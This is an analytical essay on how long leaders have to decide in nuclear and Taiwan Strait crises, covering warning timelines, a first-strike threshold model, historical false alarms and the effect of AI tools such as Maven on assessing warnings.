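How much harm another ten or twelve hours of silence would do depends on what a government stands to lose by waiting. The time left for its leaders to deliberate, the decision window, is a matter of subtraction:

*decision window = time before an option is lost − (time to detect + assess + report + carry out an order)*

A leader's deadline depends on the option being considered as well as the weapon's flight time. A leader who hopes to shoot down an incoming missile has less time than one who only means to retaliate at some point. At Congress's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied how much time an American president has to decide. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) defines a constrained window as one in which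 a government may see a chance to achieve something before its situation worsens or a course of action disappears. Some of these windows last hours or a few days, and "highly constrained" ones last minutes. A president can always let the window close and keep deliberating, so a deadline binds only a leader who thinks missing it would be worse than acting in time.

The table works out the window for three cases. An asterisk marks an assumption chosen for illustration.

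| | Nuclear missiles fired at the United States | A missile fired across the Taiwan Strait | A collision with an uncrewed American vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option at stake | Launching land-based missiles before they are hit | Getting alert fighters into the air | Recovering the vessel |
| Time before it is lost | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 8 hours* |
| Detect | 1 minute | 1 minute* | None* |
| Assess | 3 minutes | 3 minutes* | 2 hours* |
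| Report | 6 minutes | None* | 1 hour |
| Carry out an order | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 hours* |
| **Decision window** | **7 minutes** | **Minus 2 minutes** | **2 hours** |

### An intercontinental missile

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The figures in the first column come from Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), a minute-by-minute timeline of a Russian attack. (This Blair was a former missile launch officer, not the admiral of the 2001 crisis.) American satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust about a minute after launch. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under attack. Officers then spend about five minutes reaching the president and any advisers they can find, and the head of Strategic Command takes another minute to explain the threat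 and the possible responses.

The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, from roughly the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The first Russian warheads could land in the twenty-seventh minute, and the last ten minutes are needed to confirm the president's identity, send the order, check it at the launch sites and get the missiles out of their silos. Advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

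Other published estimates of the same window vary widely, and interpreting them requires knowing which steps each one subtracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Detecting the attack, assessing it and briefing the president must all fit into the remaining time.

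The time needed to carry out the order is uncertain too. A 1975 study for the RAND Corporation, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in part, found that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If this step took seven minutes rather than the ten Bruce Blair estimated, leaders would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven.

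A president who waits too long to launch the land-based missiles risks losing them but can still retaliate with submarines and bombers. On Bruce Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, and bombers attack many hours later. The IDA study describes American nuclear forces as highly survivable for this reason. It treats an attack on the country's leaders or their means of sending orders as a greater concern, because a president who cannot reach the submarines cannot order them to fire.

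China's leaders have only recently begun to gain a window of this kind. According to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can probably confirm the warning later in the missile's flight. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s New China Report*, lists these timings among the details exclusive to the report, so there is little to check them against.

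A rough estimate for Beijing assumes a 30-minute missile flight, an alert in the fourth minute, and the American times for briefing a leader (six minutes) and carrying out an order (ten). That leaves Chinese leaders about ten minutes to decide. Without satellites to give that alert, Beijing would depend on radar, which on the American timeline detects missiles only ten to fifteen minutes into their flight. Chinese leaders would then have about a minute and a half at best, and no time at worst.

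The satellites would help much less against an American submarine firing from nearby. If its missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, the same calculation would give minus five minutes, leaving leaders no time to decide. A country that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards doesn't face this deadline. The satellites give Beijing time to launch before the warheads land, an option it could not realistically have used without them.

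### A missile across the Taiwan Strait

Short-range missiles based opposite Taiwan could reach the island in six to eight minutes, according to an analyst quoted by the Bangkok Post. The physics gives a similar answer. Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, sets out a formula for missiles with a range of up to about 500 kilometres, launched for maximum range. The speed the missile needs when its engine cuts out is roughly

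*v = √(g × (r − 2h))*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *r* the range and *h* the altitude at which the engine stops. Take a target 300 kilometres away and a cut-out altitude of 30 kilometres. The missile needs a speed of about 1.5 kilometres a second, and then coasts for a little over four minutes. If its engine burns for 70 seconds, as Fetter's figures show for the Soviet-designed Scud-B, the whole flight takes about five and a quarter minutes. At 500 kilometres it takes about six and a half. These estimates ignore air resistance.

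The second column of the table shows whether Taiwan could get its alert fighters off the ground before a missile with a seven-minute flight time hit their runway. An air force officer told the Taipei Times (2025) that the fighters are expected to take off within five minutes of an order. Even if Taiwan detected and assessed the launch as fast as the United States would, and passed on the warning instantly, the fighters would need two minutes more than they had. That leaves no time for anyone in Taipei to make a decision, so either commanders must have standing permission to launch the aircraft on warning, or the aircraft must already be in the air.

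Aircraft pose a similar problem. In 2024, two Chinese fighters came within 41 nautical miles of the northern port of Keelung. The Taipei Times reported that Chang, a retired Taiwanese general, said a Chinese warplane could reach the Presidential Office from there in four or five minutes, while Taiwan's fighters need at least six to take off and intercept it.

Earlier warning does not make every option available. During exercises in December 2025, the PLA fired rockets from Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, using a launcher with a range of 280 kilometres. An analyst quoted by Focus Taiwan said that the rockets could hit most of western Taiwan and that the island lacked suitable interceptors. With an extra minute of warning, people might reach shelters, but it would not help Taiwan shoot the rockets down.

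Taiwan has spent heavily on early warning. Its mountain-top radar at Leshan can detect a launch up to 5,000 kilometres away (Chung, *Taiwan, US count on giant radar system for early warning*). In July 2026 Taiwan said the radar had tracked a Chinese ballistic missile fired from waters near the mainland's southern coast (Wang, 2026, *The radar system that Taiwan says tracked the PLA’s ballistic missile launch*). When Taiwan decided to buy the radar, analysts expected it to add about six minutes of reaction time, which the South China Morning Post's *On the defensive* reckoned was about enough to telephone the president. Six minutes is nearly the whole flight of a short-range missile, so better radar can do little more against missiles fired from just across the water, though it may help a good deal against missiles fired at Guam or Japan. Leshan would also be an obvious early target, and without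 it each later attack would take longer to detect.

Warning can begin before a launch, however. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Much Time?* argues that surprise attacks are almost impossible today because surveillance makes military preparations hard to hide. The surprise attacks that worked, such as Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, generally depended on the victim refusing to acknowledge the signs. An invasion of Taiwan would require gathering large numbers of ships and troops and large amounts of supplies, which would probably give weeks of warning.

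Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, is less confident. In June 2026 he said that the warning time for a Chinese attack was shortening, and Taiwan held five days of drills to test whether its forces could respond at once. *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (Blanchard, 2026) reports that some Taiwanese drills now assume that China suddenly turns a regular exercise into an attack. Both arguments can be right. Satellites may photograph every ship that leaves harbour without showing whether the fleet is going to an exercise or a war. Routine exercises don't change how long it takes to detect a Chinese build-up, but they lengthen the time needed to work out its purpose, possibly until the first missile is in the air. They provide better cover for a missile strike or a blockade than for a full invasion, which needs far more shipping than an exercise does.

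### A collision with an uncrewed vessel

The third case is invented. A Chinese coast guard cutter patrolling east of Taiwan collides with an American uncrewed surface vessel and disables it. Washington wants the vessel back because of the sensors on board. A Chinese tug could have it under tow in eight hours, and the nearest American warship is three hours away.

The hour allowed for reporting is based on the Hainan collision, when the State Department called in its officials a little under an hour after the aircraft hit each other. If officials then need two hours to establish what happened, the president has two hours left to decide whether to send the warship. Live video from the vessel might save most of the hour spent on reporting, leaving the president nearly three hours to decide.

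China's leaders might have no time to decide at all. According to the Quincy Institute, a report of a military incident is likely to travel from the unit on the spot to its theatre command, one of the PLA's five regional commands, then to the office that handles the PLA's foreign relations, and then to the Communist Party's top foreign policy commission. The institute also cites insiders who say that senior civilian leaders can probably now watch real-time video from the scene. The video would speed up the report but help less with the questions that Chinese participants in simulations tend to ask before they contact the other side, such as who is to blame, whether the event could have been an accident and how close it was to Chinese territory. Decisions in Beijing have probably become somewhat faster since 2001, but if a first meeting again took ten or twelve hours, the tug would be gone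 before China's leaders agreed on a position.

The absence of a crew also changes the bargaining. In simulations, Chinese players have been willing to let foreigners search for missing people in waters that Beijing claims, but not to let them recover a ship or an aircraft there. If the vessel has no crew, only its recovery is left to negotiate, and that is the harder issue. However, Beijing would also have no crew to detain, and the detention of the 24 crew members made the 2001 crisis urgent for Washington. The Americans could not abandon those people, but they could write off an uncrewed vessel and so give themselves as long as they liked.

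The length of this window depends mainly on how much Washington wants the vessel back, and hardly at all on how fast anything moves. A president who publicly promised to recover it would create a deadline that the loss of the equipment alone would not.

### What each technology does to the sum

Leaders have more time when sensors detect an event sooner, as China's satellites do, and less when something hides an attack. In Bruce Blair's timeline, cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines close to the American coast would probably go undetected until they reached their targets. The detection time would then equal the whole flight time, leaving the president no time to decide.

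Hypersonic missiles reduce the time leaders have mainly by flying low. China's DF-17 carries a glide vehicle that travels at five to ten times the speed of sound, according to the Bangkok Post. By Fetter's figures, an ordinary ballistic missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres is moving faster than that when its engine cuts out. But the ballistic missile climbs hundreds of kilometres high, so a distant radar can see it for much of its flight. A glider at an assumed height of 40 kilometres stays below the horizon of a sea-level radar until it is about 700 kilometres away, which leaves four to seven minutes before it could reach the radar. Satellites could still detect the heat of the rocket that launched it, so leaders would get the first alarm on time, but radar would take longer to confirm the alarm or show where the weapon was going.

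Using short-range missiles or moving launchers closer reduces the time before an option is lost, regardless of any changes to sensors. Better protection for the targets increases it. If Taiwan's fighters were in shelters that could survive a first salvo, the option of using them would not be lost after seven minutes.

Software can shorten assessment and reporting. The Quincy Institute says AI can process more information and give faster warnings, but also that it can "excessively compress decision times". If an AI system assesses a launch in one minute instead of three and nothing else changes, the leader gains two minutes. But the leader's time can shrink if officers present the assessment sooner and expect a decision sooner, or if the opponent uses similar software to attack sooner.

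Automation that carries out orders faster lengthens the window, because the leader can wait longer before giving an order. If American missiles could leave their silos five minutes after an order instead of ten, the president would have twelve minutes to decide instead of seven. Leaders lose the decision to automation only if they delegate it, for example by allowing an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, to fire as soon as its sensors indicate a threat. They usually make that choice long before a crisis. The pressure to delegate is greatest when the window is negative, as in the second column of the table, and someone or something else has to decide.

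A change that saves one side time may leave the other side with less. Suppose each government speeds up its own forces by five minutes, and its attacks therefore arrive five minutes sooner. Both have spent a great deal of money, but their leaders have only as long to decide as before. They are worse off if they saved some of that time by skipping checks.

Some remedies do not depend on acting faster. The IDA study suggests giving a president better-prepared advisers, clearer displays of critical information and more non-nuclear options. It also recommends making nuclear forces and their communications harder to destroy, so that waiting to use them is less risky. It discusses giving up the option of prompt nuclear use in some or all circumstances, which would remove the deadline, but recommends against this on the grounds that the option helps to deter attacks.

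### When fear makes striking first attractive

A short window can lead to an attack only if leaders also think that waiting could leave them worse off than striking. A simple model, related to Schelling's work on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, shows how the possible losses from waiting and from striking interact.

Let *a* be the cost to a government of a war in which it strikes first, and *b* the larger cost of a war in which its enemy does. Let *p* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the enemy is about to attack. If the enemy does not attack, peace continues and costs nothing. Striking costs *a* for certain. Waiting costs *b* with probability *p*, an expected cost of *p × b*. A government that wants only to keep its expected cost down will strike when

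*p × b > a*, or in other words when *p > a/b*

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the government attacks only when it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If more accurate missiles could destroy most of its aircraft on the ground, raising *b* to 200, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A fear that the government could have lived with before is now enough to make it attack, even though it has not become more aggressive or suspicious. If it then spreads its aircraft over more airfields and brings *b* down to 120, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

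The Quincy Institute's manual likewise warns that leaders become more willing to take large risks when rapid offensive moves bring a military advantage. One of its examples is a Chinese pre-emptive attack on American forces. The manual also reports that some Chinese fear Washington will close off their options before or during a crisis, which makes doing nothing look worse to them than escalating.

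Time enters the model through *p*, the government's estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose a warning, possibly a false alarm, makes a government think an attack is 40 per cent likely. It waits if its threshold for striking is 60 per cent, but if the threshold is 30 per cent, it strikes unless it has time to check the warning and lower its estimate first. A short window and a low threshold are therefore far more dangerous together than either is alone.

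The model treats *p* as a fact about the enemy, but the enemy is making the same calculation. Suppose China's leaders will strike if they put the chance of an American attack above 30 per cent, and they currently put it at 20 per cent. American commanders scatter their aircraft to protect them. This raises the American threshold, which is stabilising, but if it also raises China's estimate to 35 per cent, China strikes. The model also assumes a single choice between attacking and waiting. Governments can put forces on alert, send an envoy or wait an hour and reassess, and each of these may be better than either choice in the model. The model also leaves out allies, disagreements among leaders and the fact that nobody can measure *a* and *b*.

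Its most important simplification may be that peace costs nothing. A government might think that it will lose Taiwan for good if it does not act. Let *c* be what it expects to lose if it waits and no attack comes. It will now strike when

*p > (a − c)/(b − c)*

With *a* at 60, *b* at 100 and *c* at 50, the threshold is 20 per cent, which is lower than the threshold produced by doubling *b*, even though no weapon has changed. Once *c* exceeds *a*, the government would attack even if it were sure that the enemy would not. The numbers are invented, so they cannot show whether fear or ambition matters more in Beijing, but they illustrate why a missile's speed is not enough to predict whether anyone will fire it.

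### Does technology shorten crises?

The people most worried about speed think that more and more of a crisis will move faster than leaders can follow. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask why the smaller wars of the Cold War never led to a great-power war. Part of their answer is that governments had hours to decide and some slack to restrain the forces they backed. They expect autonomous systems and shorter timelines to reduce that slack. Their mechanism is plausible, but they judge only the direction of the effect, not its size. They rely on historical cases and other literature because no great-power crisis has yet happened at machine speed.

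Sceptics such as the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge reply that political aims and strategy drive escalation. Talmadge argued in 2019 that new technology more often helps leaders to do what they already had reasons to do. On this view, *c* matters more than *b* in the model, because a Chinese government determined to take Taiwan would find a way to do it with slow weapons, and one that wanted to avoid a war would look for ways to slow down fast weapons.

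An experiment gives the sceptics some support. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised an invented state whose ally was being threatened by a nuclear rival. Researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One received intelligence about how far the rival used AI in its national security system, while the other knew only that the rival had AI capabilities. Both groups faced the same scripted moves by the rival, which became more violent in each of three rounds.

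In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in which tools they chose (diplomatic, economic, informational or military) or in how forcefully they used them. They also did not differ later in how high they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. To leave room for diplomacy, some wanted to slow operations down, and some who knew about the rival's AI proposed attacking its decision systems. But in the third round, after heavy conventional strikes, the players who did not know how the rival used AI retaliated significantly harder than those who did.

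The games provide useful evidence about uncertainty but fairly weak evidence about speed. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could not show what would happen without it. With 29 players, a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The games suggest that experienced officials try to slow a crisis down when they can, but nobody had to choose a response in seven minutes, so we don't know what officials would do without that option.

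A third view holds that fast decisions help to prevent wars. The IDA study argues that a visible ability to respond promptly makes an enemy less inclined to gamble that an attack will paralyse Washington, or that Washington will respond only after the enemy has fortified its gains. The idea is old. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, excerpted by the National Security Archive, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might destroy American missiles in their silos. Defenders of this posture also deny that it leaves nuclear forces on a hair trigger. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* argues that being able to launch within minutes of a presidential order is different from being on the verge of launching.

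In the model, this argument works if a prompt and certain response raises only *a*, the enemy's loss from striking first. If *a* goes from 60 to 90 while *b* stays at 100, the enemy's threshold rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and everyone is safer. But forces that can respond quickly can often attack quickly too. If they also raise the enemy's *b* to 200, its threshold falls to 45 per cent, below the original 60. Fast forces deter best when they could survive an attack and would be little use for starting one. Missiles in known positions within reach of the enemy's airfields are close to the opposite, because they are vulnerable to attack and useful for starting one.

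### Minutes in an engagement, days in a negotiation

These arguments often concern different lengths of time. People who worry about machine speed are thinking of engagements, such as a fighter approaching Taipei or a missile crossing the Strait. The sceptics are usually thinking of the political contest, in which governments decide what they want and what they will accept. The deterrence argument also depends less on minutes than its critics assume. The IDA study considers a response to an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war the most likely case for prompt nuclear use, and it expects pressure to act within hours or a few days, without a definite deadline.

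The Cuban missile crisis involved both timescales. Nitze worried about having only minutes of warning, while the bargaining took days. The collision off Hainan was over in seconds, but the letter of regret came on the eleventh day. Faster aircraft or better software would hardly have shortened the argument over the words "very sorry". The two governments spent most of the time deciding what they could accept and waiting for each other to decide.

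So the sceptics have the stronger case on how long a political crisis lasts, and the worriers are right that leaders can no longer take part in some engagements. The main danger is that an engagement lasting a few minutes can take away options that leaders expected to have for days. The deaths of two sailors beside a gas tanker, for example, might make it politically impossible to send a letter that leaders still had time to draft. Koo's drills involve the same difficulty. If China turned an exercise into an attack, Taiwanese units that waited for instructions might be destroyed before any arrived. But units that did not wait could mistake an exercise for an attack and start a war while officials in Taipei were still trying to find out what was happening.

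## Establishing what has happened before acting on a warning

Those officials in Taipei would be working from a warning. A warning passes through several machines and people before it reaches anyone with the authority to act, and errors can occur at every step.

### From sensor to report

After a run of false alarms, two American senators investigated how the United States would learn of a Soviet missile attack. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how satellites first detected the heat of a rocket motor and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Radars detected the missiles themselves some minutes later. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so something that causes a false alarm from a satellite is unlikely to cause one from a radar as well.

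The readings went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its computers combined them and sent the result to three other command posts, which also received some of the sensor data directly. Duty officers at the four posts then held a conference. If they could not rule out a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people and could order precautions. A third kind of conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

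Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to many harmless things. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have been threats to North America. Four alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

### What AI now does

A commander in the Pacific has to follow ships, aircraft and radio traffic as well as missiles. The American military increasingly does this with the Maven Smart System, software supplied by the company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces in the Middle East were feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite and drone video, a person checks the labels, and everything appears on one map. Language models can search thousands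 of these detections for patterns over time.

All the American combatant commands now use Maven. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. This is good evidence that Maven finds targets quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could detect whether a war was about to start, because everyone already knew that the war with Iran had begun.

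Maven has also reached the headquarters that handles missile warning. DefenseScoop reported that Palantir's 2024 contract would initially cover five commands, including Indo-Pacific Command and Northern Command, which shares its commander with NORAD. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* lists satellite imagery, location data and intercepted communications among the data Maven will combine there. Neither outlet describes Maven as part of the missile-warning system.

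The evidence about China comes mostly from procurement requests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* reports that the PLA wanted AI to support decisions, improve sensors and fuse data. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests for flight-path analysis and for a system that uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to control groups of uncrewed vehicles. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* says the decision systems are meant to anticipate an adversary's movements and make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. These requests show what the PLA wants, and much of it may not be in service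 yet.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collects the data could give them far more time to question what they see. But their commanders decide whether they can use the time that way, and may prefer a faster answer.

### The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

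On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the official account for President Jimmy Carter, reports that officers began to notice anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radars that were working normally detected none, and satellites had detected no launches. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Even so, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

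Other accounts of the 1979 false alarm are less clear-cut. In a headline to records it has since published, the National Security Archive says that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, that an attack was under way. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that testers could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a story from Robert Gates, later defence secretary, that the alarm woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m., and that he was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned it was false. But Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Gates may have had the wrong hour, or the wrong alarm, since another began at about 2:26 a.m. in June 1980.

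The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes a tense period in which Washington was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising an exercise there in the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the monitoring bunker, decided that the report was false because he had been told to expect a massive strike and the screens showed only five missiles. According to Russia Matters, ground radars also showed no attack. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Forden thinks the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes.

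The third alarm came from a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow a month earlier, but the letter never reached the radar crews. In a Washington Post article that Senator Roberts (1998) attached to the congressional speech *NATO Expansion*, David Hoffman reported that the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine and could have hit Russian submarine bases within five or six minutes. A Russian president who wanted to retaliate before enemy missiles landed had about eight minutes to decide. The radar operators risked a reprimand for a false alarm, but they feared the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty also thought it safer to pass the alert on than to take the blame for a disaster. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used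 his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. One former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that he would give it three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He also says that Moscow's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. If so, that policy deserves part of the credit that the popular story gives to Petrov alone for preventing a nuclear war in 1983.

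Forden is more hopeful about technology. In 1979 and 1995, satellites that showed no massive attack helped reassure the people in charge. In 1983, a satellite gave a false warning, and radars contradicted it. More sensors can therefore calm a crisis if people have time to check the data and the sensors do not all fail in the same way.

### What one alarm is worth

How far to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. Suppose also that the prior chance of an attack, meaning the chance before the alarm, is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 such moments there will be one attack, which the sensor will almost certainly detect, and about ten false alarms. Only one alarm in eleven is real. In general,

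*chance of attack after an alarm = (0.99 × prior) / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))*

The result of the first calculation becomes the prior for a second sensor. The table gives the chance of an attack on a calm day and in a crisis that has raised the prior to 1 in 100.

| What the sensors report | Calm day (prior 1 in 10,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
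| Two independent alarms | 99% | 99.99% |
| One alarm, while a second independent sensor stays silent | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two alarms, if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second | 49% | 99% |

A government that would strike once it thought an attack was 60 per cent likely would do so after a single alarm in a crisis, but not after the same alarm from the same sensor on a calm day.

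On a calm day, waiting for confirmation is plainly worthwhile, because ten alarms in eleven are false. The case for waiting is less obvious in a crisis, when an alarm is already 91 per cent likely to be real. But if the second sensor then stays silent, that likelihood falls to 9 per cent. This would happen after about one crisis alarm in ten, and in most of those cases waiting would prevent an attack on a country that had done nothing. After the other nine, the government would have used up minutes confirming what it already believed.

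The least reliable number is the prior, the chance of an attack before any alarm, because nobody can estimate it by counting past nuclear attacks between great powers. If frightened leaders put it at 1 in 100 when it is still 1 in 10,000, they will take an alarm to mean a 91 per cent chance of attack when the real chance is 9 per cent. A crisis may also make sensors less reliable, because more ships, aircraft and missiles are moving and could set off false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to 1 per cent, an alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack with a prior of 1 in 100.

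The history fits this reasoning but is a weak test of it, because only one of the three alarms above, that of 1983, came at a time of high tension. In 1979, officers were sceptical from the start partly because tensions were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if tensions had been higher or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

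### Why sensors are rarely independent

The last row of the table shows how much shared faults matter. If only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, two alarms on a calm day mean a 49 per cent chance of attack instead of 99 per cent. If half of them do, the chance falls to 16 per cent.

American officers encountered a fault of this kind on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, about 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. A few minutes later the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles too. Both sets of numbers came from NORAD over the same line, so the second did not confirm the first, although it appeared to. To check that the line was working, NORAD constantly sent a message with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a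 faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers disbelieved their screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks. The senators concluded that the system had worked, because people had caught the computer's mistake. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, doubts that a human in the loop guarantees so much. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet they kept following their checklists. Twenty-four minutes after the first false reading, one of them called a threat assessment conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. On 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing false messages, the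 bomber crews started their engines again. Nobody came near to launching a missile on either day, but the second alert suggests that Podvig's doubt is justified.

AI could make the officers' three checks harder. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of strange numbers. Telephoning NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the software reached its conclusion. The software would probably also produce a coherent picture from bad data. Palantir promotes Maven as giving everyone "a live, synchronized view", so the command posts would no longer see different attacks. If an image model labelled a car ferry as a landing ship, officers in Hawaii and Washington would see the same mistake, and each might take the other's report as confirmation and a language model's summary as a third source.

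The remedy in 1980 was fairly simple. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command would normally have to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD also installed a display of its own outgoing messages. Users of an AI system could do something similar by opening the original image behind each label and counting reports based on the same data as one source.

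### Drill or preparation?

Taiwan more often has to judge whether a real exercise might turn into an attack, the problem Koo's drills rehearse, than whether a warning is a false reading. In May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office, the PLA held large exercises around the island called Joint Sword-2024A. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Dennis Phua points out that governments could read the exercises as a political message, an attempt at coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. The rockets that the PLA fired from Fujian in December 2025 were part of a later exercise, Justice Mission 2025. In the first moments of flight, a rocket aimed at the sea may look much like one aimed at an airfield.

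The United States faced a simpler version of this problem in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired missiles during training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference and ended it five minutes later, after following the missiles a little longer and finding that they were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

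Tracking a Chinese fleet for longer may not show whether an attack is coming. The Department of War says that in 2024 the PLA used exercises to test essential parts of an attack on Taiwan, including striking land and sea targets and closing ports. The same exercise can therefore be both training and preparation for an attack. Taipei most needs to know whether Beijing has decided to attack, but Chinese leaders may not have made that decision yet, in which case no sensor could detect it.

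A sign that appears before every drill as well as every attack does not change the odds of an attack, so AI that counts departing ships in seconds adds little if they leave port for every exercise. Preparations that a drill does not need, such as large stocks of fresh blood at field hospitals, are stronger evidence of an attack, although a government that wanted to frighten Taiwan could arrange those too. After many harmless exercises, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless. But that experience also breeds the "complacency" that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of after the 1979 alarm, and an attacker could exploit that complacency.

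### Intrusions with an unclear author and purpose

Cyber intrusions leave investigators less evidence to examine. The Department of War reports that Chinese espionage campaigns such as Volt Typhoon got into critical infrastructure in the United States and could disrupt the US military in a conflict. If engineers found hostile code in the power supply of an American naval base during a standoff near Taiwan, they would have to establish who put it there, perhaps from tools or servers that someone else could have used. Then they would have to judge its purpose, since the same access can be used for spying or sabotage. The code may have been there for years, but officials who learn of it during the standoff may well connect it to the crisis and raise their estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

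An intrusion may also affect the warning system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first and confused them. Podvig sees this as an early form of the worry about cyber attacks, and notes that this worry could affect operators' judgement. An officer trained to expect cyber attacks might mistake a broken display for the start of an attack, and so trust the warning more when the fault should make them trust it less.

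### Acting before the answer is known

Governments will often have to act before they know what a warning means. Phua proposes that they first ask whether others can see the response, whether they can reverse it if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options before anyone is confident about what is happening. He also wants governments to distinguish alerts inside their own forces from reversible readiness, visible movements, public statements and promises to allies.

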